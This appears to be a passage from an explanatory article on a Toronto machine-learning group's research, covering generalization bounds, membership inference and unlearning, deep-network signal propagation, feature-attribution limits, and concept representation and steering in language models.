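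This makes the CMI bound nearly uninformative, because the best learners for these problems need only about 1/ε² examples. For an excess error of 0.01, n and CMI are both of order 10,000 (ignoring constants), so √(2·CMI/n) stays at a constant level even as ε shrinks. The learner could keep its CMI fixed by collecting more data but training on only 10,000 of the examples. The bound would then require about 100 million examples to guarantee an error of 0.01.

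Attias and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the data distribution and must decide, for one example at a time, whether the learner trained on it. The attacker correctly identifies a constant fraction of the training set and very rarely mistakes a new example for a training example. This rules out the possibility that the CMI is large only because the model reveals a tiny amount about every example and identifies none of them. The same limit applies to measuring the information about one coin at a time, a refinement that had improved the 2020 bounds, and to any attempt to learn these problems from a small, fixed-size subset of the examples.

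The theorem applies when the number of dimensions is at least about n² log n and the learner must succeed with high probability on every possible distribution. The bad distribution can be different for each learner. The theorem doesn't show that a deep network trained on photographs or text has to memorize them, because deep networks have nonconvex losses and their training data is not chosen to be as difficult as possible. For some standard classification problems, CMI does give close to the best possible bounds.

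### Tracing, privacy and unlearning

The attacker in the 2024 paper led to the question of how much a learner leaks about its training data when it isn't differentially private. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the distribution of a method's output, so nobody can reliably tell whether that person took part. The guarantee usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and a learner without it might leak only a little or a great deal.

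In *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓ_p Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025), Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues found that a model trained in this setting can reveal a great deal about its training data. Sasha Voitovych was an undergraduate in Roy's group, and Roy is a coauthor. A learner is m-traceable if a test can identify m of its training examples on average while rarely flagging new ones. With 10,000 examples in a million dimensions, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the lowest possible excess error is about 0.01, or about 0.1 under differential privacy. At an error of 0.1, a learner can avoid revealing even one example, but at slightly lower error there is a problem on which every learner that uses its data efficiently reveals a constant fraction of its training set.

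The 2024 result covered only Euclidean distance. The new paper extends it to a family of other ways to measure the size of the parameters and the steepness of the loss. For part of that family, the lowest error a private algorithm can achieve is still unknown, and the proof gives a better lower bound on it.

In classification, unlike in SCO, a task can be impossible to learn privately without requiring the learner to memorize much of its data. One example is learning a cut-off on a line, where every point above it is labelled 1 and every point below it is labelled 0. No differentially private method can learn this task in general, but some accurate learner reveals at most a fixed number of its training examples, however many it trains on.

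Haghifam was interested in privacy before moving to Northeastern. As a student, Haghifam interned at Google Brain under Abhradeep Guha Thakurta and Thomas Steinke, one of the two inventors of CMI, and listed differential privacy as a research interest. Haghifam's later work includes a paper written at Northeastern without Roy or Dziugaite. In *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) asked how much an attacker has to know about the population.

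The attacker sees an estimate of a population's average, one person's data and some reference samples from the same population. The estimate contains deliberate noise of relative size ρ, and the data follow a Gaussian distribution. If the attacker doesn't know how the measurements vary together, a successful attack can need about n + n²ρ² reference samples. For 10,000 training examples and ρ = 0.1, that is about a million, or 100 times as many as in the training set. An attacker who knows how the measurements vary together needs only about 100 samples.

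In privacy audits, companies or researchers attack their own models to see how much information about the training data leaks. Existing attacks use about as many reference samples as there are training examples, mostly to set a threshold, and more samples would not improve them. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that the audits may therefore underestimate the risk from an attacker with plenty of public data. Their proof covers only the estimation of averages, with noise shaped to match the population, and they did not build a stronger attack on a neural network.

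Dziugaite and Roy have also worked on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of training examples from a trained model. One use is to honour a person's request to delete their data. The exact solution is to retrain the model without the data, but this takes too much computation for large models. An approximate solution that takes less computation is to continue training the existing model on the remaining data until it is close to what retraining would have produced. Roy lists two 2025 papers on the subject, both with Nazanin Mohammadi Sepahvand as first author and Dziugaite as last.

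In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) estimated how long it takes a model to unlearn each training example. Standard differential privacy assumes the worst case for every example, but many have little effect on the model. The team therefore calculated a separate "privacy loss" for each example from the size of its gradients during training. This loss is an upper bound on how different the model could be from one trained without the example.

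If training and unlearning both use noisy gradient descent, each unlearning step shrinks the upper bound on the remaining difference by a constant factor. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of an example's privacy loss, so ten times the loss adds a fixed number of steps. A small difference can remain however long unlearning runs, because the original training stopped before it had fully converged.

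The theorem requires noise, but in the experiments the privacy losses also predicted which examples were hard to remby ordinary training without noise. The theory comes from two 2024 papers, one by Eli Chien and colleagues and one by Anvith Thudi and colleagues, rather than from the CMI work. One test of whether unlearning had worked comes from Dziugaite and Roy's earlier research on straight-line paths between networks. It measures the rise in loss along such a path, with the neurons aligned. The rise was initially larger for examples with higher privacy losses, and unlearning reduced it to about the normal level.

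## Later work on large networks, explanations and language models

Li and Roy studied how signals travel through very deep networks. Bilodeau moved from prediction theory to the reliability of explanations, and Veitch now studies how language models represent concepts. Li, Bilodeau and Veitch did not take part in the research on mutual information and unlearning.

### Mufan Li and very deep networks

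A new network starts with random weights. To simplify the mathematics, theorists usually let its width n (the number of units in each layer) grow without limit while the number of layers d stays fixed. The random effects within each layer then average out, and the network's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution. But real networks can have a hundred layers or more, and small random effects add up across them.

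In a plain network with random weights and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, each layer multiplies the squared size of the signal by a random factor. This factor averages 1 and has a standard deviation of about √(5/n), where n is the number of units per layer, or 22% if n is 100. After 100 layers of that width, the product of the factors still averages 1 over many random networks, but its median is only about 0.08, because most networks shrink the signal and a few enlarge it greatly. With 1,000 units per layer, the median is 0.78. The result depends on the ratio of depth to width, d/n, so a better approximation lets both grow while keeping their ratio fixed.

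The logarithm of the signal's size is then a sum of many small random terms, so it is roughly Gaussian. Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica had found this log-Gaussian behaviour in plain networks. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, extended it to residual networks, where skip connections add each layer's input to its output. They found that slightly fewer than half of the units in these networks are active, because the signal changes less when fewer units are active and so stays in those states longer. The effect is tiny in one layer but accumulates with depth.

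Li and colleagues could not prove how large this effect is, so their theorem for standard residual networks depends on a conjecture that their simulations support. They did not need the conjecture for a modified network, in which each unit randomly keeps either positive or negative values. When depth equals width, the accumulated randomness multiplies the variance of the output by about 250 in the standard network and about 10 in the modified one. The infinite-width theory predicts no such growth. Simulated networks closely matched the new predictions, which differed clearly from those of the infinite-width theory even when the depth was a tenth of the width.

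In a deep ReLU network, the internal representations of any two inputs become almost perfectly correlated, so the untrained network gives nearly the same output for every input. James Martens and colleagues had reduced this problem by "shaping" the activation function, or bringing it closer to a straight line, and had searched for good shapes numerically. Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, worked out exactly how the shape should depend on the network's width, n. The slope should be 1 + c₊/√n for positive values and 1 + c₋/√n for negative ones, where c₊ and c₋ are constants. With c₊ = 0 and c₋ = −1, for example, a network 150 units wide has slopes of 1 and 0.92. If the slopes approach 1 more slowly than this as the width grows, the inputs still become indistinguishable, and if they approach it faster, the network behaves like a linear one.

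At exactly this rate, a stochastic differential equation (an equation for something that changes partly at random) describes the covariances between all the inputs. For two inputs with correlation ρ, it gives

dρ = [ν(ρ) − ½ρ(1 − ρ²)] dt + (1 − ρ²) dB,

where t is the layer number divided by the width and dB is random noise. Only ν depends on the activation function:

ν(ρ) = (c₊ − c₋)²/2π × [√(1 − ρ²) − ρ arccos ρ].

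If two inputs to the 150-unit network start with a correlation of 0.3, ν raises it by about 0.01 over the first 15 layers, while the random weights typically move it by about 0.3 in either direction. The infinite-width theory includes only the 0.01 increase. In simulations of 8,192 random networks with 150 layers, the new equation closely matched the whole distribution of final correlations.

The equation also predicts which smooth activation functions can make the signal explode. For softplus, a smoothed ReLU, a sideways shift of at least ln(5/4), or about 0.22, prevents this. Martens and colleagues' numerical search had produced a shift of about 0.41, above this minimum.

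Noci, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaped Transformer*, applied the method to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Roy was a coauthor. An attention layer in a transformer mixes the vectors that represent the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text. After many layers of mixing, the vectors can all point the same way, and the gradients that training relies on can vanish. The team replaced the usual attention weights, softmax(Y/τ), with

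A = I + softmax(Y/τ) − 1/m.

Y contains the matching scores between tokens, m is the number of tokens, I is the identity matrix, and the temperature τ grows in proportion to the width when the other dimensions grow with it. At a high temperature, the softmax gives every token a weight close to 1/m, so on its own it would replace each vector with the average of all of them. Subtracting 1/m removes that average, and adding I preserves most of each token's own vector. In simulations, the tokens stayed distinct through 150 layers, but the covariances degenerated when the team left out any of the three changes.

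This theory describes networks only before training. In a brief training test, the shaped transformer, which has no normalization layers, learned about as fast as well-tuned standard transformers that use them. The team had limited computing power and left larger tests for later.

Li wrote all three papers with Roy, but the idea of growing depth and width together came from Hanin and Nica, and shaping came from Martens's group. The mathematics has little in common with PAC-Bayes bounds or CMI, and generalization appears in the papers only as a future application. The 2021 paper's acknowledgments list others in the group (Bilodeau, Dziugaite, Haghifam, Negrea and Sharma) for discussions or comments. At Princeton, Li worked with Hanin and began studying how large networks change during training, a question the Toronto papers had left open.

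### Blair Bilodeau, prediction and explanations

Most learning theory assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed source. Some theorists instead assume that an adversary picks the data to make the predictor fail. *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption* (Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy, 2020) studies the cases between these two extremes.

In their setting, a forecaster makes T predictions and follows one of N experts each time. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert in hindsight. If an adversary chooses the data, the lowest achievable regret grows like √(T ln N). If the data are independent and one expert is better on average than all the others by at least Δ, the regret is only about (ln N)/Δ, however large T is.

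In the intermediate cases, the source of the data can change from round to round, but only within a fixed set of possible sources. Suppose that only N₀ of the experts can ever be the best on average in a round, and that the others are always worse than the best by at least Δ₀. The lowest achievable regret is then of order

√(T ln N₀) + (ln N)/Δ₀.

Ignoring constants, this comes to about 900 with 1,000 experts, a million predictions, N₀ = 2 and Δ₀ = 0.1, compared with about 2,600 against an adversary.

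The forecaster doesn't know N₀ in advance. A standard method, Hedge, gives each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially with the expert's past losses, at a speed set by a learning rate. The usual version is optimal at both extremes, but in between its regret can still grow like √(T ln N), as if every expert mattered. Bilodeau and colleagues tied the learning rate to the entropy of the current weights, which measures how many experts are still in contention. With 1,000 experts, the entropy starts at ln 1,000 and falls to ln 2 or less once the forecaster has ruled out all but two. This version achieves the best rate unless N₀ is 1, and combining it with Hedge achieves the best rate in that case too.

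Bilodeau later studied what a user can conclude from an explanation of a model's output. Feature attribution methods score each of a model's inputs by how much it supposedly contributed to a particular output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved limits on methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between this output and the model's average output on a set of reference cases, called the baseline. It is linear if every input gets the score it would have had on its own whenever the model adds up separate functions of each input. Two of the most common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

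A positive score doesn't always mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero score doesn't always mean that the input doesn't matter, though people often read scores this way. Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives an applicant who earns £50,000 a 70% chance of approval, and the baseline, an applicant with no income, a 50% chance. A complete method must give income a score of +20 points. That score compares the applicant with a distant baseline, so it doesn't show how the model responds to small changes near £50,000. The chance of approval could still drop as income rises from £45,000 to £55,000, in which case a small raise would hurt the applicant.

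The main theorem generalizes this. For any two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, a sufficiently rich class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, contains one model of each kind with the same score. If a test based on the scores correctly classifies every rising model at least 90% of the time, it also classifies some falling models as rising at least 90% of the time. A user who knows only the score therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing.

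This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether the scores showed which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

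Their alternative is to define the question precisely and query the model many times. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. By their formula, five random queries would detect this with more than 90% probability and no false alarms. Testing ten inputs at once would take about 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method works for a small watermark on an X-ray but not for every pixel.

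In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Robert Geirhos, Bilodeau, Kim and colleagues showed that feature visualizations, images generated to show what a part of a network responds to, can also be misleading.

Other researchers have found different limits on attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. It overlooks the repeated queries when it says that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

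Roy did not co-write the 2022 paper. Bilodeau wrote it during the Google Brain internship with Been Kim, who works on interpretability, the field the problem came from. Like the work on prediction, the paper requires guarantees that hold in every case the user can't rule out, which was also the subject of Bilodeau's thesis.

### Victor Veitch and language models

At Columbia, Veitch worked with David Blei on causal inference, which means estimating what would happen if someone changed one thing and nothing else. Veitch has also studied a similar question about concepts inside language models.

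A language model turns the text so far into a vector λ and has a vector γ for each token that could come next. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(λ·γ). According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts such as gender correspond to directions in the spaces containing these vectors, but researchers meant different things by this. Some meant that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Others meant that a linear formula, called a probe, can detect the concept in λ, or that adding a vector to λ changes the concept in the output.

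In 2024 Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Veitch published formal definitions that connect these meanings, as the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes. In the version restated in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), adding a concept's direction to the representation must make the concept more probable without changing concepts that can vary independently of it.

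The definition needs a way to measure angles, and the ordinary one is arbitrary because doubling the first number in every λ and halving it in every γ would change the angles between directions without changing any predictions. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore defined a "causal inner product", which puts concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, at right angles. The question is not settled, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

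Researchers also try to find where a model stores a piece of knowledge or a behaviour. They often edit a candidate location and count a successful edit as evidence. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned that such an edit doesn't show that the location is necessary, or the best one to edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca, a model with seven billion weights and 1,024 attention heads (the units that mix information between tokens). An earlier team had picked the 16 heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector at each. Wang and Veitch found that the same kind of edit at random heads often had no noticeable effect, which seemed to confirm that the 16 heads were special.

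They then used fine-tuning to search for the best edit at each set of heads. The best edits at 16 random heads were often as effective as those at the chosen heads, and about as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. When they tested 24 random heads one at a time, five worked just as well, even though none of the five was good at separating true answers from false ones. The quality of the earlier edits, rather than the choice of heads, explained why they had failed at random heads.

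The experiment covers one model and one behaviour, and the chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. But one counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit is weak evidence about where a behaviour is stored.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, studied the side effects of "steering", which means changing λ to bring out a concept. Suppose a model continues "He is my" with "father" (60%) or "friend" (40%), and a user steers it from male to female. Ideally, "mother" would get the 60% and "friend" would stay at 40%. The usual method adds the probe's vector β to λ, which can shift some of the 60% to "friend".

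The paper attributes the leak to a mismatch. λ represents a text, while β is a rule for measuring such representations, and adding one to the other makes sense only if the space has ordinary flat geometry. Veitch's team instead measured distance by the KL divergence between the model's predictions. Every λ has a counterpart φ(λ), which is the average of all the token vectors γ weighted by their probabilities. "Dual steering" adds the probe there:

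φ(λ_new) = φ(λ) + tβ,

where t sets the strength. If a representation with the desired probe value and the smallest possible KL divergence from the original predictions exists, it has this form. If the concept also separates cleanly from everything else, this representation disturbs the unrelated probabilities as little as possible.

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, a language model, by changing verb forms and switching from English to French. They also tested it on MetaCLIP-2, which matches images to text. Dual steering and the usual method both produced the target concept, but dual steering generally preserved unrelated probabilities and rankings better. When they steered "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, the usual method temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog the best match, while dual steering moved directly to pictures with dogs and no cats.

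The usual method sometimes also preserved the unrelated probabilities well when the direction was well chosen. Dual steering still needs a good probe, and the tests covered only the model's final layer, although people often steer earlier layers. The paper also criticizes earlier tests of the causal inner product for comparing differences between tokens' raw scores, which can stay the same while the probabilities change.

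None of this language-model research builds directly on Veitch's thesis or the ImageNet bound. Both the bound and dual steering use KL divergence, but the bound compares distributions over networks, while dual steering compares next-token predictions. The research is more closely linked to causal inference, because its definitions rely on pairs such as "father" and "mother" that differ in only one concept.

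In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, Veitch called it "plausible that we can achieve strong AI in the near-term future" and said "we should get it right" because it would have a major effect on the rest of human history. Veitch's main safety interest at the time was causality, because Veitch thought that sound decisions depend on the causal structure of the world and that any future AI system will therefore need causal reasoning.
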